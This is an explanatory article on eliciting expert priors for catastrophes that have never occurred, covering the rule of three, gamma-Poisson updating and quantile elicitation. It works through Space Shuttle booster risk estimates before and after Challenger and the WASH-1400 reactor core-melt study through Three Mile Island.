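# Expert elicitation of prior probabilities for technology catastrophes that have never happened

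## Why experts are asked for the rate of something that has never happened

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for expressing experts' uncertainty about a quantity as a probability distribution. Regulators, engineers and scientists use it when a decision depends on a number that nobody can measure in time. One such number is the rate of a disaster that a technology has not yet caused, such as the rupture of the largest pipe in a nuclear power reactor or a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). There are no failures to count, but someone still has to decide how large a break the reactor's cooling system must withstand, or whether to release an AI system.

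*Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls for expert judgment when data are sparse or do not apply to the case, when uncertainty is great, or when a problem is too complex to model accurately. *Expert opinion in risk analysis*, a conference paper on an earlier NRC study, says that some reactor accidents are so rare or so severe that no experiment can currently settle the matter. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with AI, which has little history. Developers also cannot work out an AI system's behaviour from a blueprint, because its internal structure comes from training rather than design. In his talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, M. Granger Morgan, an engineer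 at Carnegie Mellon University, warns against treating elicitation as a low-cost alternative to doing the science.

### How much an empty record rules out

A rate is the expected number of events per unit of exposure. Exposure is whatever gives the event a chance to happen, such as a flight, a calendar year, or a reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The simplest way to estimate a rate is to divide the number of events by the exposure. If the event has never happened, this estimate is zero, which would mean that the event cannot happen.

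Few people would believe that an airline carries no risk merely because it has yet to lose a passenger. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) use this example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, and statisticians call the difficulty of estimating such a risk the zero-numerator problem. During the boom in endoscopic operations, some surgeons claimed a mortality of zero in their own series of patients. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that a complication missing from a series can still occur in the next patient. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, give an asteroid example that shows how weak the evidence can be. If asteroids of a certain size strike the Earth at a true rate of 0.004 a year,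 or once in 250 years, a century of records will contain no strike about two times in three.

An empty record does rule out high rates, and a short calculation shows how high. Let the rate be λ, constant over time, and let events occur independently of one another. The probability of seeing none in n units of exposure is e^(−λn). This shrinks as λ grows, so there is some rate at which an empty record would have had only a 5% chance:

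e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, so λ ≈ 3/n.

If an event has not happened in n trials, the upper 95% confidence bound on its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no events in n trials would be less than one in twenty.

After 100 reactor-years without a core melt, the 95% upper confidence bound on the melt rate is 0.03 per reactor-year. At that rate, a fleet of 400 reactors would have twelve melts a year. After 10,000 reactor-years without a melt, the bound falls to 0.0003, which would still mean a melt roughly every eight years in the same fleet. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million reactor-years without a melt, which 400 reactors would need 7,500 years to accumulate, so operating experience alone cannot demonstrate the safety that people want from a reactor.

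Even these figures assume that future reactor-years will resemble those already counted, an assumption that new designs and ageing components break. Catastrophes large enough to kill everyone pose a further problem, which Beard, Rowe and Fox discuss as the "anthropic shadow". Observers can only find themselves in a world where no such catastrophe has happened, however high the rate was.

The upper bound is also a poor estimate, and using it as one can understate a danger even though it looks cautious. Winkler and colleagues' article describes a newborn, Casey, who was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. One baby in 250,000 has the disorder, and the test catches nearly all of them. If the false-positive rate were zero, as in the record, Casey would certainly be ill. If it were 3/13,000, the upper bound, her chance of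 being ill would be 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues consulted medical experts, formed a distribution for the false-positive rate, updated it on the 13,000 negatives and got 5.3%, about three times the chance implied by the bound. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when several such bounds enter one calculation.

A rate differs from a probability, though the two are nearly equal when both are small. Adams (2017), in a NASA note titled *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate*, gives the example of land that floods on average once in 100 years. The probability of at least one flood in ten years is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%, slightly less than the 10% obtained by multiplying the annual rate by ten.

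### The prior, the record and the posterior

What the Winkler article did for Casey is a Bayesian update. The analyst starts from a prior, the probability distribution held before seeing the data in question, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior, the distribution that results from updating on them. For a rate, the convenient prior is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ).

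Here a is the shape, b is an amount of exposure, and the mean is a/b. One can read the prior as imaginary experience, as if the expert had already watched b reactor-years and counted a melts. (a need not be a whole number.) The data enter through the Poisson likelihood, the probability of k events in exposure t at a given rate:

(λt)^k e^(−λt) / k!

Multiplying the two and dropping constants leaves λ^(a+k−1) e^(−(b+t)λ). That is another gamma distribution, with shape a + k and exposure b + t, so the posterior mean is

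(a + k) / (b + t).

Real events add to the imaginary ones and real exposure adds to the imaginary exposure.

Suppose two priors for core melt both have a mean of 1 in 1,000 reactor-years. The loose one has a = 0.5 and b = 500, and the tight one has a = 5 and b = 5,000. Both are updated on the same record, which contains no melts.

| Melt-free reactor-years | 3/n bound | Posterior mean, loose prior | Posterior mean, tight prior |
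|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 1,020 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 3,000 |

The two analysts' estimates differ by a factor of 2.5 after 1,000 clean reactor-years and by a factor of seven after 10,000, though neither analyst has made an arithmetical mistake. One core melt in the first 1,000 reactor-years would have brought both posterior means back to exactly 1 in 1,000, because the record would have matched what both priors predicted.

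The same arithmetic is used in forecasts of inventions. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) summarises a report by Tom Davidson on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do whatever people can. Two forecasters might each start with a 1 in 100 chance of AGI in the next year, the second holding that estimate ten times more firmly than the first. A hundred years without AGI would lower the first forecaster's estimate to 1 in 200 and the second's only to 1 in 110. Davidson also had to decide what to count as exposure. The reactor-year is a fairly natural unit for nuclear reactors, but nobody has agreed on one for AI. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted growth in research effort, and 15% when he counted growth in computing power.

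When an event has never happened, no prior for its probability is free of opinion. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data, looks neutral. But Epoch AI notes that applying it at the 1956 Dartmouth Conference, where AI research began, would have given a 50% probability of AGI within a year and a 91% probability within ten years.

Winkler and colleagues show how much the choice of prior matters when no events have been observed, using the example of a contrast agent given to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the 167 patients given a new agent has had one. Depending on which of the common, supposedly uninformative priors is used, the 95% upper limit on the new agent's risk ranges from almost zero to 1.8%. Those priors also place half their weight on a risk above 50%, which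 no radiologist would have considered plausible. A prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%, gives an upper limit of 0.11% and a mean of 0.022%.

In most sciences the data eventually outweigh the prior, so a carelessly chosen prior does little harm. Beard and colleagues write that priors matter disproportionately where evidence is sparse. The prior's parameters, a and b, have to reflect somebody's knowledge of pipes, boosters or AI systems, and elicitation is a way to incorporate that knowledge openly.

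Engineers routinely estimate the probability of a catastrophe by breaking it into more common steps and multiplying their probabilities. They also study precursors, events that complete part of the path to a catastrophe without reaching it. These methods help, but estimating the steps still requires judgment. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the risk that laboratory work on influenza starts a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, but they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

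### Three quantiles instead of one number

An expert who answers "1 in 1,000" has given the analyst only the ratio a/b. The loose and tight priors fit that answer equally well, and the table shows how much depends on which one the expert holds. So elicitors usually ask for quantiles, typically the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. A quantile is a value below which the true answer lies with a stated probability. The expert thinks the true answer is equally likely to be above or below the 50% quantile, or median. The range between the other two should contain the true answer nine times in ten.

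For the loose prior, the three quantiles are roughly 1 in 250,000, 1 in 2,200 and 1 in 260. For the tight prior, they are 1 in 2,500, 1 in 1,070 and 1 in 550. These quantiles clearly distinguish the two experts. The analyst works in the opposite direction, starting with the expert's quantiles and looking for the distribution that fits them best.

People give ranges so narrow that the truth falls outside them more often than stated, which is the technical meaning of overconfidence. An expert who gives 90% ranges for twenty quantities should miss about two, so one who misses eight is overconfident. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, looked at 33 applications of a method that checks experts against known answers, and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. That figure does not measure overconfidence alone, because an expert can also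 fail the check by being consistently too high or too low, but it is still a poor result for people answering questions from their own field.

Overconfidence is especially damaging in a prior for a rare event. If an expert's range is too narrow, b is too large, and the prior counts thousands of reactor-years that nobody observed as evidence. New evidence then moves the estimate too little. In the last row of the table, for example, the tight prior still yields a mean of 1 in 3,000 after 10,000 clean reactor-years, which is above the 3/n bound. An analyst can check a prior by calculating how probable the later record was under it. For a gamma prior and no events, that probability is (b/(b + t))^a. The probability of 10,000 clean reactor-years was about 22% under the loose prior and 1 in 243 under the tight prior, and the second figure is a good reason to suspect the tight prior. But a young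 technology always has a short record, and after only 100 clean reactor-years the tight prior would have passed this check easily.

### Many experts, and how an elicitation differs from a survey

Experts disagree, sometimes by factors of a hundred, but the decision-maker usually wants one distribution. Pooling combines the experts' distributions with a formula, such as an arithmetic or geometric mean. If one engineer puts a rate at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 200, roughly five times the geometric mean of 1 in 1,000. Behavioural aggregation, used in the Sheffield protocol, SHELF, reaches one distribution through facilitated discussion. Discussion lets an expert who knows of a cracked weld tell the others about it, but it also makes the experts' errors less independent and so less likely to cancel in an average. Beard and colleagues warn that a group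 can reinforce a bias that its members share.

A researcher can also survey a few hundred people and report the median reply. Beard and colleagues reviewed the literature and found this to be the dominant way of putting numbers on existential risk from AI. The median can mislead even when every respondent is careful. Suppose three people give the probability of superintelligent AI as 90%, 50% and 10%, and the probability that it would then destroy humanity as 1%, 50% and 90%. Multiplying the two medians gives 25%. Multiplying each person's two answers gives 0.9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

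A structured elicitation differs in the steps taken before and after the experts give their numbers. It starts with a question that defines the event, the exposure and the conditions, such as "core melts per reactor-year, in reactors of this design, at full power", because experts asked about "a catastrophe from AI" may each imagine a different one. The experts receive training in stating probabilities, and Beard and colleagues report that a few hours are enough to make most people's statements of uncertainty reliable. Hora and Iman (1989), setting out principles for NRC work on reactor risk, add that the organisers should choose experts for diversity of opinion. The experts record their reasons, so that if a reason proves wrong, readers can see which numbers depended on it. The organisers also state how they will combine the answers, preferably before any arrive, since choosing the rule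 afterwards could let them choose the result, for example 1 in 200 rather than 1 in 1,000.

Some protocols also test the experts. In Cooke's classical model, each expert answers seed questions from the field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, and those who do well get more weight. Touzet and colleagues want AI risk modelling to adopt elicitation with this kind of calibration. Beard and colleagues argue that this is difficult for unprecedented catastrophes, because nobody can check an expert's skill at predicting them. The nearest substitute they suggest is the expert's record on smaller, sooner events, such as short-term AI milestones, but someone who judges those well may not judge the catastrophe well.

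## The Space Shuttle's boosters: a failure probability set without a protocol

NASA, the US space agency, flew its Space Shuttle 24 times between 1981 and early 1986 without losing a vehicle. On the 25th flight, on 28 January 1986, hot gas burned through the O-rings, the rubber seals in a joint of one of Challenger's two solid-fuel rocket boosters. The vehicle broke up 73 seconds after launch and all seven people aboard died. By then, contractors, engineers and managers had made several estimates of the chance of a booster failure, and the highest was more than 1,000 times the lowest. The lowest came from experts, but nobody had run an elicitation. No one had asked the experts for quantiles, tested them on questions with known answers, or settled in advance how far a judgment could depart from the failure records of other rockets.

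NASA had some reason to distrust failure probabilities. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) reports that, during the Apollo programme, General Electric calculated the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely at under 5%. The NASA Administrator thought the number could do great harm if it became public, and he ended the work. Apollo then lost nobody in space (Jones, *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*). *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) attributes the Apollo-era error to analysts using a cautious, high failure rate for each subsystem, so that the pessimism accumulated across the calculation. NASA turned to qualitative methods, in which its engineers listed possible failures and ranked each by its worst consequence, mostly without estimating its probability.

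NASA planned to use the Shuttle to launch Galileo, a Jupiter probe with a plutonium power source, so it could not avoid probability estimates altogether. A presidential directive required the President or his science office to examine the safety of any launch of nuclear material. An interagency panel therefore needed the probability of a launch accident that would scatter the plutonium.

### From 1 in 34 to 1 in 100,000

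J. H. Wiggins Co., a California contractor, published the first study in three volumes between 1979 and 1982. Other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically between once in 59 launches and once in 34, according to the study. The Space Shuttle Range Safety Ad Hoc Committee, which oversaw the contract, made an "engineering judgment" that these rates were too high for the Shuttle because the record included motors developed 10 to 20 years earlier. It instead assumed a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for each booster. It then added a second figure, 1 in 10,000, to allow for improvements in design and manufacture that made the motors fit to carry people.

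The first of these figures is 17 to 29 times lower than the historical rate, and the second is 170 to 290 times lower. The committee had reasons for reducing the rate, but IEEE Spectrum quotes none for reducing it by that much. The figures are also hard to reconcile with each other, because two boosters that each fail once in 1,000 launches give a risk of 1 in 500 per launch, yet the Wiggins study put the risk of losing the whole vehicle at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

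The Air Force then had Teledyne Energy Systems review the question. In 1983, Teledyne's E. William Colglazier and Robert Weatherwax wrote that the Wiggins study presented the launch data, disregarded it, and assigned risk levels arbitrarily, "apparently per sponsor direction". Their claim about the sponsor was an inference, but the Wiggins study itself supports it, because its author had already written that the committee chose the numbers. Colglazier and Weatherwax reanalysed the data and concluded that the boosters' track record suggested a failure rate of around 1 in 100.

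The lowest figure came from a 1985 safety analysis by NASA's own Johnson Space Center. Engineers there gave each possible failure on their worksheets a probability level. They gave level 2 to a fracture of the booster's case or joints, which is close to what destroyed Challenger. A separate table described level 2 as "remote" and equated it with 1 in 100,000. In effect, the engineers chose a word, and the table converted it to a number 1,000 times lower than Teledyne's. Paté-Cornell and Dillon add that NASA required its analysts to treat its experts' opinions as data, and that these experts put a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight without any formal analysis of the system.

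Five weeks after the accident, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told a U.S. House committee that 1 in 1,000 was probably a little pessimistic. He put the actual risk at 1 in 100,000, "and that is our design objective". Asked how NASA had derived the number, he said it had used engineering judgment in reviewing the design because it did not think it had a statistical database. But the Wiggins and Teledyne studies had both compiled launch records. The design objective was also not evidence of the actual risk, since it stated only what the engineers hoped to achieve.

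The physicist Richard Feynman estimated the boosters' failure rate in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the report of the presidential commission on the Challenger accident. He started from a count by the range safety officer, Louis Ullian, who found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. New rockets fail more often while engineers find their design errors, so Feynman suggested 1 in 50 for mature ones. He thought special care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Because the Shuttle had two boosters, he doubled each rate to get the risk of booster failure per flight.

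| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wiggins author, on other solid rockets | 1 in 59 to 1 in 34 | Launch records |
| Ad Hoc Committee, 1979–82 | 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 per booster | "Engineering judgment" |
| Teledyne, 1983 | About 1 in 100 | Launch records, reanalysed |
| Johnson Space Center, 1985 | 1 in 100,000 for a fractured case or joint | A worksheet category, "remote" |
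| Ullian's count, in Feynman | 1 in 25 per rocket | 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights |
| Feynman, for mature rockets | 1 in 50 per rocket, perhaps below 1 in 100 with special care | The same count, adjusted by judgment |

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives Weatherwax's prediction as 1 in 35 for the loss of a crew, which differs from the entry of 1 in 100. Doubling 1 in 100 to account for two boosters gives 1 in 50, which explains only part of the difference.

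Feynman found the same disagreement over the Shuttle's main engines. NASA's managers put the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's own engineers at the Marshall centre, who reported to those managers, at 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Feynman showed the steps behind his own estimate. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and three times in the second. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so his guess implies at least one surprise in 500 engine-missions, not counting known problems that engineers had not yet solved.

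### What 24 clean flights could show

By January 1986 the Shuttle had also flown 24 times without a loss. If flights are independent and each has a probability p of loss, the probability of that record is (1 − p)^24, which is 0.786 at p = 1 in 100 and 0.9998 at p = 1 in 100,000. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would therefore still have given 1 in 100 a 44% chance of being right. Favouring the lower rate by 20 to 1 would have taken about 300 flights without a loss, and the Shuttle flew only 135 times in its 30 years. For 24 such flights, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 8 on the probability of loss per flight, so the record was compatible with a vehicle far more dangerous than the engineers feared.

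The 25th flight was much more informative. A loss on that flight had a probability of 0.01 under one hypothesis and 0.00001 under the other, a ratio of 1,000. Taking all 25 flights together,

0.786 × 1,000 = 786,

so the full record favours 1 in 100 over 1 in 100,000 by nearly 800 to 1. A manager who had given the engineers' figure only a 1% chance of being right would have lowered that to 0.8% after the 24 clean flights and raised it to 89% after the accident.

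The accident was much weaker evidence against the committee's figure. The probability of 24 clean flights followed by a loss is about 0.001 at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 0.008 at 1 in 100, so the record favours the higher rate by only eight to one. The 25 flights also could not settle how high the rate was, since 1 in 25 fits them only about twice as well as 1 in 100. An analyst still needed the history of other solid rockets to distinguish between these rates.

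These calculations treat every flight before Challenger as a plain success, which leaves out some of the best evidence NASA had. On several of those flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings or blown past them, as precursors of the accident. Feynman objected that officials took the flights' survival as evidence of safety, when the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. On one flight the gas had eroded a third of a ring's radius. Tests had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, which an engineer would already consider a design failure. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a Bayesian analysis in which Kaplan found that the Shuttle's near-misses before Challenger could have indicated a much higher failure probability.

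### Testing NASA's reasons

The committee was right that old motors are an imperfect guide to new ones. Feynman agreed, and lowered his estimate from 1 in 25 to 1 in 50 for that reason. A committee of the National Academies that reviewed NASA's risk assessment in 1988 used the same rate, 1 in 50 for a mature solid rocket motor, which gives 1 in 25 for a pair. It suggested splitting that rate by type of failure and then asking how the Shuttle's design and failure modes differed from those of earlier rockets. Under this approach, an expert who wants to lower the estimate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 1,000 has to name improvements that would have prevented 19 of every 20 past failures. To reach 1 in 100,000, those improvements would have to have prevented all but one in 2,000.

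The Shuttle's boosters were also new, which should have raised the estimate. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, report that new launch vehicles have failed much more often in their early flights than risk analyses predicted, because analysts typically modelled a mature vehicle whose early faults engineers had already fixed. The Thor rocket failed in five of its ten launches in its first year, according to Benjamin and colleagues. The Ad Hoc Committee made an allowance for the age of the other motors, but IEEE Spectrum does not report any allowance for the Shuttle boosters being new.

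NASA's second reason was that people would be aboard. Its Johnson Space Center wrote that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also pointed out that NASA rejected the historical record of rockets but defended its own figure by citing the past success of crewed flight. A contributor to the spaceflight forum collectSPACE observes that NASA had flown about 30 crewed missions before the Shuttle without losing a crew in flight. Thirty missions without a loss rule out only loss rates above about 1 in 10. Those crews had also flown on liquid-fuelled rockets, so their record was no evidence about large solid boosters.

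The remaining argument was that strict control of design, parts and inspection made standard failure rates too pessimistic for crewed spaceflight. Careful work does reduce failures, and Feynman allowed for this by suggesting that a rate below 1 in 100 might be possible. But NASA would have needed measurements to show that it had cut failures a thousandfold. Early in the programme, it had decided not to use reliability numbers in designing the Shuttle, reasoning that verifying them would take an impractical amount of testing. It put no counters on components to record their running time. James Ehl, a NASA safety official, told IEEE Spectrum that people assumed 28 flights had produced 28 flights' worth of data, when NASA had perhaps three or four tests from the first development flights. After the accident, the presidential commission learned that O-ring damage had been worse in cold weather,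 and it repeatedly asked witnesses why nobody had systematically compared damage with temperature before the launch.

### Estimates after the accident

Galileo still needed launch approval, so analysts re-estimated the boosters' failure probability with more data. Statisticians combined the failure records of five military solid-rocket programmes with the Shuttle's flights before and after Challenger. They tried several Bayesian methods, which gave fairly similar point estimates for the boosters on the Galileo flight.

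Suppose an analyst starts with a prior that counts the history of mature solid rockets as one failure in 50 booster flights, then adds the Shuttle's own record. The first 24 Shuttle flights add 48 booster flights with no failure, which lowers the estimate to 1 in 98 per booster. Challenger adds two booster flights and one failure, which raises it to 2 in 100, or about 1 in 25 per Shuttle flight. If the analyst instead counts all 121 failures in 2,900 flights at full weight, the Shuttle's record barely changes the estimate, which is about 1 in 12 per Shuttle flight both before and after the accident. A prior worth one failure in 100,000 booster flights would still give about 1 in 50,000 per booster after Challenger.

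In December 1988 the contractor Planning Research Corporation completed a new risk study for NASA. It estimated the chance of losing a Shuttle between launch and the release of its payload at 1 in 78, with an uncertainty of a factor of two. Paté-Cornell and Dillon describe a 1993 update of this study, which used Bayesian methods to add newer evidence, and a fuller analysis in 1995, which covered every phase of a mission and estimated the chance of loss at between 1 in 230 and 1 in 76. Unlike the booster figures, these estimates also cover the engines and other systems. They also apply to a changed vehicle, since NASA had redesigned the booster joint after the accident.

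NASA later used what it had learned in 30 years to recalculate the risk of the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied the Shuttle's most recent risk model to the vehicle as it stood at each major milestone. The risk of losing vehicle and crew hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It then fell in steps after major events, by almost a factor of ten over the whole programme. Hamlin's figures, as reproduced by Benjamin and colleagues, start at 1 in 12 for the first flight. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. After NASA later stopped using Freon to apply the insulating foam on the external tank, more debris struck the orbiter and the risk rose by about 80%. Foam debris caused the loss of Columbia and its crew in 2003, and the changes that followed reduced the risk by about 35%.

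The retrospective figures are estimates too. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper account of a NASA study that gave slightly higher figures, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. At those rates, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss was about 7%. At a constant 1 in 12, it was about 12%. The early crews may have been lucky, or the model may overstate the danger because its builders knew which parts later failed.

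Even a thorough analysis in January 1986 would probably have given too low a risk. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed study would have found, mostly because of dangers that the two shuttle accidents later exposed. If the true risk was about 1 in 10, such a study would have given about 1 in 50, the same as Feynman's figure of 1 in 100 per booster when applied to both boosters.

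## Reactor core melt: from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study to formal expert panels

Nuclear regulators commissioned a detailed accident analysis more than a decade before Challenger. Their earlier estimate came from a poll of experts. In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated for Congress that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, used the poll to put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year. The AEC admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

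In 1972 the AEC set out to calculate the probability instead. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led about 60 people for three years, and the NRC took over as regulator before they finished. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. US commercial reactors of the same type had run for only about 200 reactor-years, without a melt. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year, which is about 300 times the study's estimate.

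### Building a core melt from smaller failures

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and it melts if nothing carries that heat away. Rasmussen's team considered two ways a melt could begin. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe or other part breaks and the cooling water escapes. In a transient, an event such as a power cut forces the reactor to shut down. Either leads to a core melt only if the systems that should then cool the fuel also fail.

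The team traced these paths with event trees. An event tree starts from one initiating event and branches at each safety system, with one branch for success and one for failure. The probability of a path is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each failure along it, given the failures before it. One path at a pressurised-water reactor, the commonest US type, began with the loss of power from the grid:

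- The plant loses grid power 0.2 times a year.
- The backup system that feeds water to the steam generators then fails with probability 0.00015.
- Nobody restores grid power within about an hour, with probability 0.2.

0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006, or about 1 in 170,000 per reactor-year.

The first and last numbers came from experience with power cuts. The middle one came from a fault tree, which starts from the failure of a whole system and traces back through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, down to parts with known failure rates. If a system needs both of two power supplies, and each has a 0.001 probability of failing, the system's probability of failing is about 0.002. If either supply is enough, and they fail independently, the probability is 0.000001. In this plant, two reactors shared one of the emergency diesel generators, and the fault tree included the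 resulting loss of reliability in the backup system.

The method can produce probabilities far too low to check against any operating record. For a boiling-water reactor, the other US type, the team calculated that the systems for removing heat after a shutdown would fail in 1.6 of every million shutdowns. At ten shutdowns a year, that gave about one core melt in 60,000 reactor-years. Two hundred reactor-years would have included about 2,000 shutdowns. By the rule of three, 2,000 shutdowns without a failure would have ruled out only failure probabilities above 1 in 670, which is more than 900 times the team's figure.

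WASH-1400 used expert judgment mainly to set failure rates. Goossens and Cooke, in *Expert judgement*, call it the first study to use expert judgments extensively. Reactors had not run long enough to provide rates for most of their pumps and valves, so the team borrowed rates from coal-fired power stations, chemical plants and other industries. Specialists then raised the rates, and widened their ranges, for parts that would have to work in radiation and hot steam. The team usually allowed each rate to be wrong by a factor of three or ten in either direction, and occasionally 30. It gave every rate a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A computer then drew values at random from these distributions to find the spread of the result. The final range for core melt was a factor of five either way, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year.

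At the pressurised-water reactor, pipe breaks between half an inch and two inches across contributed most to the chance of a melt. Large pipe breaks, which had dominated safety debates, contributed much less because the team thought they were ten times less likely.

The team also checked its total against operating experience. Commercial and military power reactors had together run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident affecting the public, which suggested a rate below 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. Large accidents are usually rarer than small ones, and the NRC report stated that power reactors had not even had abnormally high fuel temperatures. The core-melt rate should therefore be well below 1 in 1,000, and the team's estimate of 1 in 20,000 was only 20 times lower than that. But fuel had partly melted in 1966 at Fermi 1, a small sodium-cooled power reactor near Detroit. The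 team could reasonably leave Fermi 1 out of a study of water-cooled reactors, but it is harder to see why it should then count naval reactors as evidence.

### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC asked an outside group to review them. The group, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, included past critics and defenders of the study. Its *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) endorsed event trees and fault trees and recommended that the NRC use them more. The group could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but it was certain that the estimate's range was too narrow.

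The group accepted the use of judgment in principle, pointing out that handicappers' odds on horse races agree well with results over the long run. Rasmussen's team had estimated the probabilities of individual steps, mostly in areas where engineers had experience, rather than guessing the probability of a core melt directly. The group was more worried about judgments with no experience behind them, such as the team's estimate of a one in ten million chance per year that the steel vessel holding the core would rupture. It also complained that readers often could not tell which numbers were data and which were opinion.

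The worst example concerned control rods, which stop the chain reaction. The team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in a hundred had a cause that disabled all three, they would fail together once in a million. The team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean:

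√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower bound was absurdly low, and there was no evidence that the true value lay at the geometric mean, midway between the two bounds on a logarithmic scale. Their arithmetic mean is about 500 times higher. Rasmussen's team treated earthquakes similarly. If an earthquake had a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling one safety system, its chance of disabling two lay between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, depending on how closely the failures were linked. The team chose a value near the geometric mean.

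Both examples involve common-cause failures, in which a single event disables several parts that were supposed to back one another up. Ignoring such failures can make a calculated probability thousands of times too low, and component failure rates contain almost no information about them. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had just caused one by burning through the cables of many systems at once. Rasmussen's team had judged that fires contributed little to the risk of a melt. After analysing the Browns Ferry fire, it estimated the chance of a melt caused by fire at 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, about 20% of the total from all other causes, and concluded that its judgment still held. The Lewis group was unconvinced, and had similar doubts about earthquakes and accidents started by operators.

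The team had also studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others, without widening the range to allow for differences between them. It also could not prove that its trees included every important path. The group disagreed about how much missing paths mattered. Some members thought they could raise the estimate by at most a small multiple, because otherwise warning events would have started to appear. Frank von Hippel, a physicist, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the melt rate was far below the limit set by experience.

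The group said that a factor of five was too small but did not suggest a replacement. Lewis later told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. An industry reply, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that WASH-1400's average was probably 12 times too high and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. People therefore agreed that the range was too narrow even when they disagreed about the direction of the error.

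### Three Mile Island

Six months after the review, on 28 March 1979, the core of a year-old pressurised-water reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The pumps feeding its steam generators had stopped, a relief valve then stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped. WASH-1400 was much better at identifying the main sources of risk than at estimating how large the risk was. Rasmussen's team had identified transients, small losses of coolant and human error as leading contributors, and Lewis and colleagues had criticised the NRC for not changing its priorities to match.

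Large US commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years by the time of the review. Assuming a generous total of 400 by the time of the accident, WASH-1400's central rate gives a 2% chance of at least one melt, and the top of its range gives just under 10%. The accident was surprising on the central estimate, but one event could not refute that estimate.

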